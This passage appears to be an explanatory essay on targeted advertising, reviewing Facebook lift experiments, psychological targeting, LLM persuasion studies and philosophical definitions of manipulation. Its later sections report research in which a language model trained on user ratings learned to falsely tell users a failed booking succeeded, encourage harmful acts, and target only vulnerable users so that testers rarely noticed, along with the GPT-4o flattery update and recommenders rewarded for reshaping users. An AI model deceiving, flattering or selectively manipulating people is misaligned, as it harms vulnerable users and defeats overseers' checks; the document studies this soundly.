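*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, chosen to represent large Facebook experiments in the United States. The typical experiment lasted 30 days and involved about 7.4 million people. Across all the outcomes advertisers tracked, the median lift was 9%, but the average was 52% because a few campaigns had very large effects.

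The researchers also tried to estimate the same lifts without the control groups. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to convert. One method matched people who saw the adverts with similar people who didn't. The other, double machine learning, used one model to predict who would see an advert and another to predict who would convert. It then combined the predictions to correct for differences between people who saw the adverts and people who didn't.

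| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase or registration | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even with some of the best behavioural data in the world, the better method overstated the typical effect on final steps almost fivefold. A platform's data can be good enough to predict what people will buy without being good enough to measure what its adverts caused.

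At a median lift of 5%, about 20 out of every 21 people who converted after seeing an advert would have done so anyway. Gordon and colleagues cite a review of 432 experiments on Google's display network that found similar median lifts of 8% for purchases and 16% for site visits.

These experiments have limits. *Close Enough?* included only large campaigns whose advertisers chose to run a test, and counted only outcomes with at least 5,000 conversions in the group that could see the adverts. Employees of Facebook or Meta co-wrote both studies, though their main finding, that the usual methods exaggerate what adverts achieve, is unfavourable to the company. All the data predates GEM and LLaTTE, so lifts may be larger now.

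Meta's random assignment of users to test and control groups seems sound. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* compared the groups in 3,204 lift tests from 2025 on 86 user characteristics, including the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each person. Only 0.16% of the differences between the groups were large enough to matter by a common standard.

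### Why advertisers often can't tell whether adverts pay

An advert can increase sales and still lose money. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, and the adverts cost $2.8 million in total. In half of the experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

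This is because people's spending varies widely compared with the cost of advertising to them. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose a shop's customers spend $5 each on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $50. If the shop makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales and the adverts cost 10 cents per person, the adverts must raise average spending by 20 cents for the shop to break even.

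Even with a million people in each group, chance alone gives the difference in average spending a margin of error of about 14 cents either way, or 7 cents of profit. With a cost of 10 cents, the margin of error on the return is 70 percentage points either way. A campaign that exactly breaks even could easily look as if it had lost half its money or earned a 50% profit.

This weakens the common argument that companies wouldn't spend so much on targeted advertising if it didn't work, because many advertisers don't know how well it works. It also weakens the opposite argument, that targeted advertising doesn't work, because a test that finds no significant effect on sales often can't rule out one large enough to be very profitable. The six insignificant results at Facebook therefore don't show that those adverts did nothing.

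Combining many experiments makes the picture clearer, which only a platform can easily do.

### What off-platform data adds

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They estimated how much advertisers paid for each extra customer, meaning someone who would not have bought without the adverts. They also estimated how that cost would change if Meta could no longer use data from other websites and apps to decide who sees an advert.

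The median cost per extra customer was $38.16. With the median loss in effectiveness, it would rise by 31% to $49.93, so $1,000 of advertising would bring in about 20 extra customers instead of 26. Small advertisers would lose disproportionately. Adverts that used the outside data also brought in more long-term customers per dollar, so the extra sales weren't all one-off purchases.

This is some of the best evidence that behavioural data helps adverts change behaviour, because the experiment counted only the extra customers that adverts brought in. If the data only helped Meta find people like Ana, it would not lower the cost of an extra customer. But at the median, adverts would keep about three-quarters of their effect without the outside data. Meta would still know what people do in its own apps, and an advert can make people aware of a product without much information about them.

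The estimate is an average over purchases of all kinds, and it doesn't show how the data helps. Meta could be using the data to find people who need a pram this month, or people who tend to give in to a countdown clock. Wernerfelt and colleagues measured the benefit to advertisers. One of the researchers, Robert Moakler, works at Meta, which has an interest in showing that the data is valuable. Still, the experiment was large and used real control groups, so a large error is unlikely.

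### Matching adverts to personality

Advertisers could use behavioural data to choose the message as well as the audience. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Facebook campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers had a database of millions of users' likes and their scores on a personality questionnaire, from which they picked out the likes that went with the highest and lowest scores. People who liked "Making People Laugh", for example, tended to be extraverts, and people who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverts.

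The largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, showed adverts written for extraverts and adverts written for introverts to women in both groups. Women whose adverts matched their group were no more likely to click than the other women, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The absolute numbers are tiny. The campaign reached 3.13 million women and led to 390 purchases, 238 after adverts that matched the woman's personality and 152 after adverts that did not. Matching was associated with about five more purchases per 100,000 women reached.

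A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched adverts to people's openness to experience, meaning how much they prefer novelty to the familiar. People who saw matching adverts were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. Most of this effect came from people low in openness, and the difference wasn't significant among those high in openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to people who already played similar games, a fairly introverted audience. A message about winding down after a hard day led 0.37% of them to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" message.

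Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the comparison wasn't properly random, because Facebook's delivery system chose who within each audience saw each advert. If the system showed the matching adverts to people who were already more likely to buy, purchases would differ even if the wording had no effect.

*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of such studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The delivery system would have to favour the matching combinations of audience and advert specifically, because a single keen audience, or a single advert that attracted better buyers everywhere, wouldn't produce the pattern. This is plausible, though, since the system is designed to find the right people for each advert.

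The crossword campaign gives some reason for concern because its two adverts clearly didn't get the same treatment. Among people high in openness, similar numbers saw each advert (29,277 and 27,763). Among people low in openness, who produced most of the effect on installations, 18,210 saw the matching advert and only 8,926 saw the other one. Budgets or auction prices could explain this gap.

Later evidence shows that the problem Eckles and colleagues described is common. The 2025 study that found Meta's lift tests well balanced also examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare adverts without a control group. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded a threshold that only 0.16% exceeded in the lift tests. The researchers found no imbalance when both adverts had identical settings, including where they could appear, but only 20 of the advertisers' tests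 met these conditions. These results don't show how much of the 2017 result came from delivery, because Matz and colleagues ran different campaigns on an older system.

Researchers also disputed what the results meant. Sharp and colleagues argued that the results refuted the case for psychological targeting, but Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected that argument in *Reply to Sharp et al*. Neither side could settle how much the adverts changed behaviour overall (the lift), because the campaigns compared one message with another and had no group that saw no adverts.

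On balance, the experiments make it plausible that matching a message to personality helps a little, at least with some products. They don't support the idea that a personality profile gives an advertiser control over someone, a claim that became popular with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Matz and colleagues note that they used only one like per person, so a fuller profile might work better.

### When the profile is wrong

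Targeting can help only to the extent that the data behind it is accurate. Data brokers sell ready-made audiences, such as men aged 25 to 34 or people interested in fitness. Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested some of these audiences in a 2019 study in *Marketing Science*. Compared with picking people at random, buying an audience improved the chance of reaching someone with the desired attribute by between 0% and 77% on average. Because audiences cost extra, they were often not worth buying for cheap advertising space.

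People who look up the interests that Facebook has assigned to them often find the list superficial, and sometimes wrong. Such errors are less of a problem for ad-serving models than they seem, because the models work directly from a person's history and don't need labels. Inaccurate profiles are a bigger problem for brokers, whose labels have to be true to be useful, and for anyone who wants to write a message around a person's supposed fears or character.

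### Personalised messages from language models

Matz and colleagues needed each version of their adverts to be written in advance. A language model can write a version for every personality type at almost no cost, and later experiments have tested whether messages tailored this way are more persuasive.

In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people read AI-written iPhone adverts aimed at different personality traits. With the advert for extraverts, people were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. For openness, the increase was $19, which could be due to chance. Participants stated what they would pay but did not have to buy a phone.

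*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four studies with between 440 and 804 people in the United Kingdom, who each rated the persuasiveness of ten political adverts. People found adverts that suited their personality more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports follow-up experiments in which adverts matched to personality remained more persuasive even when people knew about the targeting. Similarly, in the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly.

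People can rate an advert as persuasive without changing their minds. The researchers defend their use of these ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. Squaring that gives 0.17, so the ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in attitudes or intentions, and people don't always act on those.

Two larger studies from 2025 measured people's opinions before and after a conversation. One was led by Francesco Salvi, who later led the book experiment. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation, it changed opinions more than human debaters did. Without those facts, its advantage over people wasn't statistically significant.

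Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues then tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and hundreds of political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation added little compared with either. The study deserves more weight than Salvi's on this question because it was much larger and compared personalisation directly with other methods. It suggests a company wanting a persuasive chatbot would gain more from the kind of training that produced AdLlama than from collecting data on each user.

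These findings may not carry over to shopping. People often have long-standing political views that are part of how they see themselves, and few people feel that way about everyday products, so shoppers may be easier to sway. An advert can also succeed just by reminding a person who already wants something, whereas a political argument has to change what someone thinks. On the other hand, changing an answer on a questionnaire is free, while a purchase costs money and the buyer soon finds out whether the product is any good.

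The debate experiments also used a different kind of personalisation from targeted adverts. They gave language models a few facts about a person, such as age or politics, rather than thousands of records of what the person had looked at and bought. For a shop, the most useful fact may be that someone's running shoes are two years old, which is very helpful for deciding what to offer but almost no use for winning an argument. Hackenburg's result is good evidence that a demographic profile adds little to a political argument, but much weaker evidence about whether a purchase history would help a chatbot sell.

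### Small effects on a very large scale

For a typical campaign in *Close Enough?*, adverts led to about two extra purchases or similar actions for every 10,000 people who saw them. The typical campaign reached around five million people with 22 million showings, so it would have produced about 1,000 extra actions, or one for every 22,000 showings. These last two figures are only rough because they combine medians, but almost every showing clearly changes nothing that the advertiser can measure.

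The total effect can still be very large. Advertisers spent about $63 billion with Meta in the third quarter of 2026. At the $38 per extra customer that Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated, this would buy about 1.7 billion extra customers, counting a person once for each company that gains them. The real number could be far lower, because $38 is the figure for the median advertiser, the largest advertisers' costs may be very different, and the estimate is a few years old. Even at ten times that cost, the total would be about 165 million.

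An advert can win customers for one company without increasing total purchases. In a lift test of a sock company's advert, someone in the control group sees another company's advert instead, and may buy that company's socks. The test counts this as a sale that the first company's advert would have won, even though the person buys one pair either way. Adding up lifts across advertisers therefore exaggerates how much advertising changes total spending. None of these experiments measured whether the buyers were better off.

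An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Two extra purchases per 10,000 people could mean that the advert raised everyone's chance of buying by 0.02 percentage points, or that it raised the chance by 20 percentage points for one person in a thousand and had no effect on the rest. The lift test would give the same result in both cases, unless the researchers knew in advance which people to look at separately. If such a group exists, an ad-serving model may learn to pick it out, because people who respond strongly to an advert are also more likely to buy after seeing it.

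## How optimisation can become manipulation

Suppose a lender advertises high-interest loans on Instagram and pays the platform for each loan someone takes out. The advert is truthful and carries a "Sponsored" label. The ad-serving model has learned that people with a certain pattern of activity are most likely to accept a loan at one in the morning, a few days before payday. It therefore shows one such man the advert at that time, though nobody at the lender or the platform chose the timing.

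An advert may have a large effect on a few people even when its average effect is small. Whether anyone has manipulated those people depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

### Three definitions and one advert

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The man knows that the advert is for a loan, but he can't tell why it reached him at that hour. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a psychiatrist's adverts reach people who seem to be depressed, and only at the times of day when they feel worst. They would call that manipulative, though they see little wrong with showing a doctor's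 contact details to visitors to a health website.

A lot of manipulation happens in the open, so a definition that requires secrecy leaves it out. People usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty, and it can work anyway. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the hidden-influence view for this reason. Suppose the platform added a line under the loan advert: "You are seeing this now because people like you tend to borrow at this hour." The influence would no longer be hidden, but the man might still take the loan. In the book experiment, a warning and labels left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

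The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers the loan advert with or without the extra line, but applying it requires telling a weakness from a need. The advert meets a need if the man's boiler broke at midnight and this is the cheapest loan he can get, but it reaches him when his judgement is poor if he is exhausted and would have refused after a night's sleep. The model gives the same probability in both cases, because its data shows only that people like him accept.

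Some other definitions say that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, the influence must work without any deliberation, as people once believed subliminal advertising did. The loan advert doesn't meet this definition, because the man reads the interest rate and fills in a form. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that such a strict test would also excuse guilt trips and peer pressure. If any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview count too.

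Jason Hanna's version lies between these extremes. It defines manipulation as the use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. By that standard, the loan advert is manipulative if the late hour makes the man weigh the cost less carefully than he would at noon. A lender could investigate this by offering the same loan to randomly chosen people at both times and asking the borrowers a month later whether they were glad they took it. That makes Hanna's version more useful for judging ad systems than one that depends on what the man knows about targeting.

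None of these definitions settles whether he is worse off. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when it leads to a better choice, such as healthier food. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs separate evidence. A bad loan offered openly can also ruin someone without manipulating them.

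### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes the word "intentionally", but nobody intended the choice of hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an algorithm tests many versions of an app's design and keeps those that lead to more purchases. The resulting design could have features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does and the algorithm therefore can't manipulate. Some philosophers take a middle position and call such influence "manipulation-like".

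Klenk answers that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever method works without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) adds that an influence can be unintended without being an accident. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because it is optimised to do so, whether or not any engineer had a particular viewer in mind. In the same sense, the timing of the loan advert is not an accident.

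*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a more demanding notion of intent. A system intends an outcome if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One test is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A trained ad-serving model would keep giving the loan advert a high estimate at one in the morning even if people had stopped accepting the loan. The next version, trained on the new responses, would lower the estimate, so the adaptation happens in the cycle of logging, retraining and testing, which people run.

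*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them, and does not require intent. This definition fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a sponsor, but it fits the loan advert badly because the label reveals the objective and only the reason for the timing is hidden.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for the intention behind manipulation in the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the user's own aims, or else asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Foreseeability seems the most useful test for advertising because it depends on what a company knew or could have measured, rather than on whether a ranking model has intentions. A platform that learns that people often regret loans they take out at night, and changes nothing, is more to blame than one that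 had no means of finding out.

### A ranker that never sees regret

In the simplest case, optimisation can work against people without secrecy and without the system identifying a weakness in them. In an invented example, two products compete for the same ad space, and both sellers bid $10 per sale and have the same quality score.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of purchase per showing | 4% | 3% |
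| Value of one showing | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Purchases per 10,000 showings | 400 | 300 |
| Purchases the buyer regrets | 200 (half) | 15 (one in twenty) |
| Purchases the buyer doesn't regret | 200 | 285 |

A ranker that uses only purchase data will show Product A every time. Over 10,000 showings, this produces 100 more sales than showing B, but 185 more purchases that buyers regret and 85 fewer that they are happy with. Making the model more accurate won't help, because its estimates are already correct. To rank B above A, the platform would have to subtract at least $5.41 from each product's value for every purchase the buyer regrets.

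Returns can partly correct this. If everyone who regrets buying A sends it back for a refund, its seller gets only half as much from each sale and should bid about $5. Showing A is then worth $0.20, so B wins. The problem is worst when a purchase is hard to undo, or when the regret comes too late to affect the seller. For example, a borrower can't get back the interest already paid on a loan.

In the example, half of A's buyers regret their purchase, perhaps because the advert misled them or caught them at a bad moment, or because the product breaks. Only some of these reasons would count as manipulation, but the ranker treats them all alike.

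### When a platform learns what looks good

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model of "glossy" products, which look better than they are. The paper's examples include mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with polished graphics and early wins, then earn money from in-game purchases.

In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product has a quality of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). Only bad products produce bad news. They all do so eventually, but some start out glossy, which hides the bad news until the gloss wears off. The user knows that some products are glossy but not which ones, and becomes more confident in a product the longer it goes without bad news. The platform charges what the user believes the product is worth.

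Without extra data, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product the user thinks most likely to be good, and each time bad news arrives, it switches to the next most likely. Because the price equals the expected quality, the user breaks even on average.

Data from similar people lets the platform learn which products are glossy for this user. The user doesn't realise this, and so infers nothing from which product the platform chooses to show. Suppose the user thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products start out glossy.

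- The platform sees that one product isn't glossy. That rules out some of the ways it could be bad, so its chance of being good rises to two-thirds. The user pays 0.50 at first for something worth 0.67 on average.
- The platform sees that the other is glossy, so it must be bad. The user pays 0.50 for something worth nothing.

Which product the platform offers depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, bad news will soon end sales of the glossy product, so the platform earns more by offering the better one, and the user gains from the platform's knowledge. If the gloss lasts a very long time, the platform offers the glossy product, which it knows to be worthless, because that product earns more reliably. It produces no bad news, so the user's confidence grows and the price can rise from 0.50 towards 0.67. The better product still has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and without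 gloss to hide it, the user would find out.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's profits rise whether gloss is short-lived or lasting. Users are better off when it is short-lived. When it lasts, they are worse off, and the total of profits and users' gains also falls.

A wider choice of products can make the problem worse. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. If the gloss lasts long enough and the user sees little difference between the products, the platform will offer a glossy one whenever it can. The proof requires the platform to have enough products already, which a platform with tens of millions of adverts would have.

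Manipulation through behavioural data depends on users not understanding what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any surprising offer as a warning, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform might then be unable to use its knowledge even to help them. Zardiashvili describes the persuasion knowledge model, a marketing theory that people learn to discount adverts as they become familiar with sellers' tricks. A borrower knows that lenders praise their own loans, but he is much less likely to take into account the hour at which the advert arrived.

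The model leaves out a lot. Its platform has no competitors and sets the prices itself, whereas on Instagram the sellers set prices and the platform earns money from their bids. The model also assumes the platform knows perfectly which products start out glossy, though Acemoglu and colleagues say their main results still hold when they relax this assumption. The model doesn't show how common long-lasting gloss is, but it suggests that behavioural data should help buyers most with products they can judge quickly, such as socks, and is more dangerous with products whose costs come late, such as loans.

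### What exact persuasion would do to prices

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform picks the product but doesn't change what the user wants. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies adverts that directly raise the amount a person is willing to pay, when the seller can choose whom to persuade and by how much.

In Dai and Koh's main example, the values people place on a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a single seller charges everyone the same price. The cost of persuading someone to value the product more grows with the square of the increase, so doubling the increase costs four times as much. A person's gain is what the product was worth to them before the advert, minus the price. The prices below are Dai and Koh's, and the other figures follow from their assumptions.

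| Advertising | Price | Share who buy | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| The same push for everyone, chosen to maximise profit | 0.57 | 57% | 0.08 |
| A different push for each person, chosen to maximise profit | 0.82 | 82% | −0.19 |
| A different push for each person, chosen to benefit buyers | 0.27 | 94% | 0.25 |

A seller normally loses customers by raising the price. With precise persuasion, the seller can avoid this by charging 0.82 and using adverts to raise the valuation of everyone who values the product between 0.18 and 0.82 to exactly 0.82. Someone who valued it at 0.60 would have paid 0.50 without advertising and gained 0.10, but now pays 0.82 and loses 0.22. The higher price can also hurt buyers the adverts never target. Someone who valued the product at 0.95 still buys it, but their gain falls from 0.45 to 0.13.

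The last row shows that the same power can help buyers. If adverts bring in enough people who would pay only a little, the seller earns more by cutting the price to reach them. Most of the benefit goes to people who would have bought anyway. The few people the adverts persuade pay slightly more than the product was worth to them. But someone would have to run the advertising for the buyers' benefit, which advertisers don't pay platforms to do.

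Whether the persuaded buyers lose anything depends on whether their gain is measured by how they valued the product before the advert or after it. Dai and Koh analyse both measures. The later valuation is the right one if the advert makes the product more enjoyable, as a brand's image does for some people. Using it changes the average gain in the third row from −0.19 to about 0.016, because people whose valuation the advert raised to 0.82 pay exactly that amount. The average is still far below the 0.125 they would have gained without advertising.

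Real advertising is far less precise than this, as the small lifts in the Facebook experiments show. Most sellers also have competitors, which limits how far they can raise prices. Dai and Koh's result is best read as a warning that better persuasion could hurt buyers by raising prices, even if nobody bought something they hated.

### Making people easier to predict

A system could also learn to change people over time. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender whose developers score it on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might shift a person's interests, or drive away the people whose tastes are hardest to guess.

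The log loss described earlier shows how making people more predictable could improve a model's score. If someone clicks on half of the ads they see, in no discernible pattern, even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.69 per showing. If they click on 1%, the loss is 0.056. A system that could make the first person behave like the second would look much more accurate but earn far less from clicks. An incentive to make people predictable is therefore different from an incentive to make them buy, and a company would soon notice a model that made people more predictable but less likely to buy.

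A system that maximises the sum of its rewards over time also has an incentive to choose today's post partly for its effect on what the user will want tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a diagram, adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which each recommendation affects the user's later state of mind, which in turn affects later rewards. The system won't necessarily act on this incentive, since it may lack the data or the capacity to discover how.

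Researchers have also tried to reduce such effects. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed, then penalising changes outside a "safe" range. In its tests, the penalised systems stayed significantly closer to that range. Someone still has to decide which changes are safe, though, and this is difficult because people's tastes change anyway and some systems, such as those that recommend mathematics exercises, are meant to change their users.

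### What a short-sighted ranker can still learn

Most ad-serving models don't plan, because their training gives them no credit for making someone easier to sell to next month.

Suppose an advert for a casino-style game has a 1% chance of a click today, but seeing it makes a person more interested in such games. Their chance of clicking rises by one percentage point on each of the next 100 adverts for these games, which adds one expected click. A rival advert has a 1.5% chance of a click and no lasting effect. If each click is worth the same, a ranker that counts only the immediate click picks the rival. A system that also counted later clicks would value the game advert at 1.01 expected clicks and pick that instead.

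This weakens the argument that ad-serving models learn to reshape people, but doesn't rule out every way they could. Krueger and colleagues tested whether the way developers choose between models could bring the incentive back. They gave a learner a simple prediction task in which one kind of wrong answer made the next round easier. The learner didn't exploit this when trained in the ordinary way. They then trained several copies side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best. The learners now often gave that wrong answer, although the scoring rule hadn't changed. In a simulated news feed, the same procedure made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

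Companies choose between ad-serving models by running A/B tests and keeping the version with more conversions. Each person usually stays with one version for the whole test, so if a version happens to show more casino-style adverts and its users come to like such games, the extra clicks count in its favour. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push systems towards long-term manipulation in this way, even if each model predicts only immediate responses.

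It is unclear how strong this pressure is in practice. Krueger and colleagues built the simulated feed so that recommendations changed users, so it can show how selection might strengthen such changes but not whether real adverts cause them. A/B tests also miss effects that take longer than the test to appear. Choosing between a few complete versions is a less effective way to find a subtle strategy than training that adjusts billions of parameters at once. Most versions that win these tests probably do so because they predict better.

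Krueger and colleagues tried moving learning algorithms between groups of users so that none could benefit from changing the people it served. This worked in their simple tasks but not in their simulated news feed.

Selection also acts on the adverts themselves. Advertisers copy whatever sells, so an advert that exploits a weakness can spread without any model planning it. Carroll and colleagues think something similar may have happened with clickbait and angry posts on social media, though they add that supply and demand could explain part of the pattern. To promote sensational posts, a ranker only needs to learn that they get more immediate clicks, and platforms have had to demote such posts deliberately.

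Ad-serving models are more likely to exploit weaknesses people already have than to create new ones. That could change if they are trained on longer-term results. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that several platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning on long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. Such training would also reward a system more for influencing what people want later.

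### Models that learn whom to mislead

An experiment with language models showed that exploiting an existing weakness doesn't take much foresight. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to write what had earned a thumbs-up.

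In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model had safety training and rarely behaved in these ways at first, but both behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

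Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98% of users, so to please them all, the model had to tell the two groups apart. It learned to do so from descriptions of the users' characters. It encouraged the vulnerable users to do harmful things and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about two bad ones.

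The usual safeguards worked poorly. Even when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, though the model did better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

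The researchers made the vulnerable users easy to recognise by hinting in their descriptions that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. They report that the result held without those hints, as long as the groups still differed in some way. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. However, none of the users were real, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the four settings, in which people enjoyed the harmful actions they took, was unrealistic.

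Like Williams and colleagues' model, a tool that combined an ad-serving model with a text generator such as AdLlama would have information about the individual, freedom to choose the wording, and a reward that depends on the response.

The general problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Newer work by Shen and colleagues, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during ordinary conversations about advice.

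Neither case reproduces the 2% result with real people. The GPT-4o update flattered users in general, and Shen and colleagues' finding is about agents pursuing hidden incentives, not models that learned from ratings which users to mislead.

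## Whether consumers gain or lose

A platform that has a lot of data about people can use it to serve them better or, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, to sell them things that disappoint them. To find out which happens on real platforms, researchers have to work out what people would have bought, paid and avoided without the adverts.

### The arguments for gain and for loss

A runner who needs socks has to find out what is on sale, compare prices and judge which shops are reliable. Economists call this time and effort a search cost, and a well-aimed advert can reduce it. According to *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022), when search costs fall, people can compare products easily and should be better informed, sellers should have to compete harder, and rare or niche products should become easier to find.

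Small sellers have the most to gain. A company that makes socks for very wide feet might have one potential customer in every thousand people, so it would waste nearly all the money it spent on adverts shown to everyone. Competition from such companies could even help people who ignore adverts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Deisenroth, who works at Meta, and colleagues, which found that markets became more concentrated and prices rose in the United States after digital advertising became less effective. Advertising also pays for services that people use for free.

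The opposing argument is that people who don't search may miss a better or cheaper offer. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) reviews economic models in which this happens. In one, sellers aim their adverts at people who already like their product and avoid those who compare prices, which lets them compete less on price. Sellers also have a reason to advertise their most profitable products, which may not be the ones people would like best.

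An advert that reaches someone at a weak moment can prompt an impulse purchase, which the platform records as a success. Behavioural data could also help a seller judge how much a person would pay, or help a fraudster find victims. Many people dislike being tracked, whether or not anyone misuses the data.

Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti write in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* that the advertising industry contends regulating behavioural adverts would harm advertisers, publishers and consumers. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection and the Future of Online Advertising*, Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, has replied that there is little robust evidence that anyone benefits except the companies that handle the data. That claim is too broad, since Wernerfelt and colleagues found that outside data makes it cheaper for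 advertisers to win an extra customer, but the evidence that consumers benefit is thin.

### Adverts compared with search results

Schnadower Mustri and colleagues tested whether adverts offer people better deals than they could find by searching. They asked 487 people in the United States to browse randomly chosen websites on their own computers and copy the links from adverts for physical products. This produced 1,169 usable adverts. Research assistants recorded each product's price, brand and seller, then searched Google for a competing product.

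About a week later, participants rated the advertised products, the alternatives from Google, and some random products taken from other participants' adverts.

The adverts helped smaller sellers. The typical seller in an advert had about 7 million website visits a month, compared with 52 million for one in the search results, and participants were less familiar with the advertised sellers. But the advertised sellers were somewhat worse. They averaged 3.41 out of five stars on a review site, compared with 3.53 for sellers found by search. Many more of them had an F, the lowest grade, from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that grades businesses.

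The price results depend on the comparison:

| Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|
| Similar product from a search | Search result 10% cheaper |
| Identical product, average of the other sellers on the first page of results | Advert 7.75% cheaper |
| Identical product, cheapest of those sellers | Advert 7.9% dearer |

The paper's summary mentions only that adverts were associated with higher prices for identical products, which is true of the last row but not the one above it. The last row is a hard test for any seller to pass. There were nearly five other sellers on average, so a seller no different from the rest would be more expensive than the cheapest of them about five times out of six. The cheapest price is still the relevant comparison for someone willing to read a page of search results, but the advert was the better deal for someone who would have clicked on a result at random.

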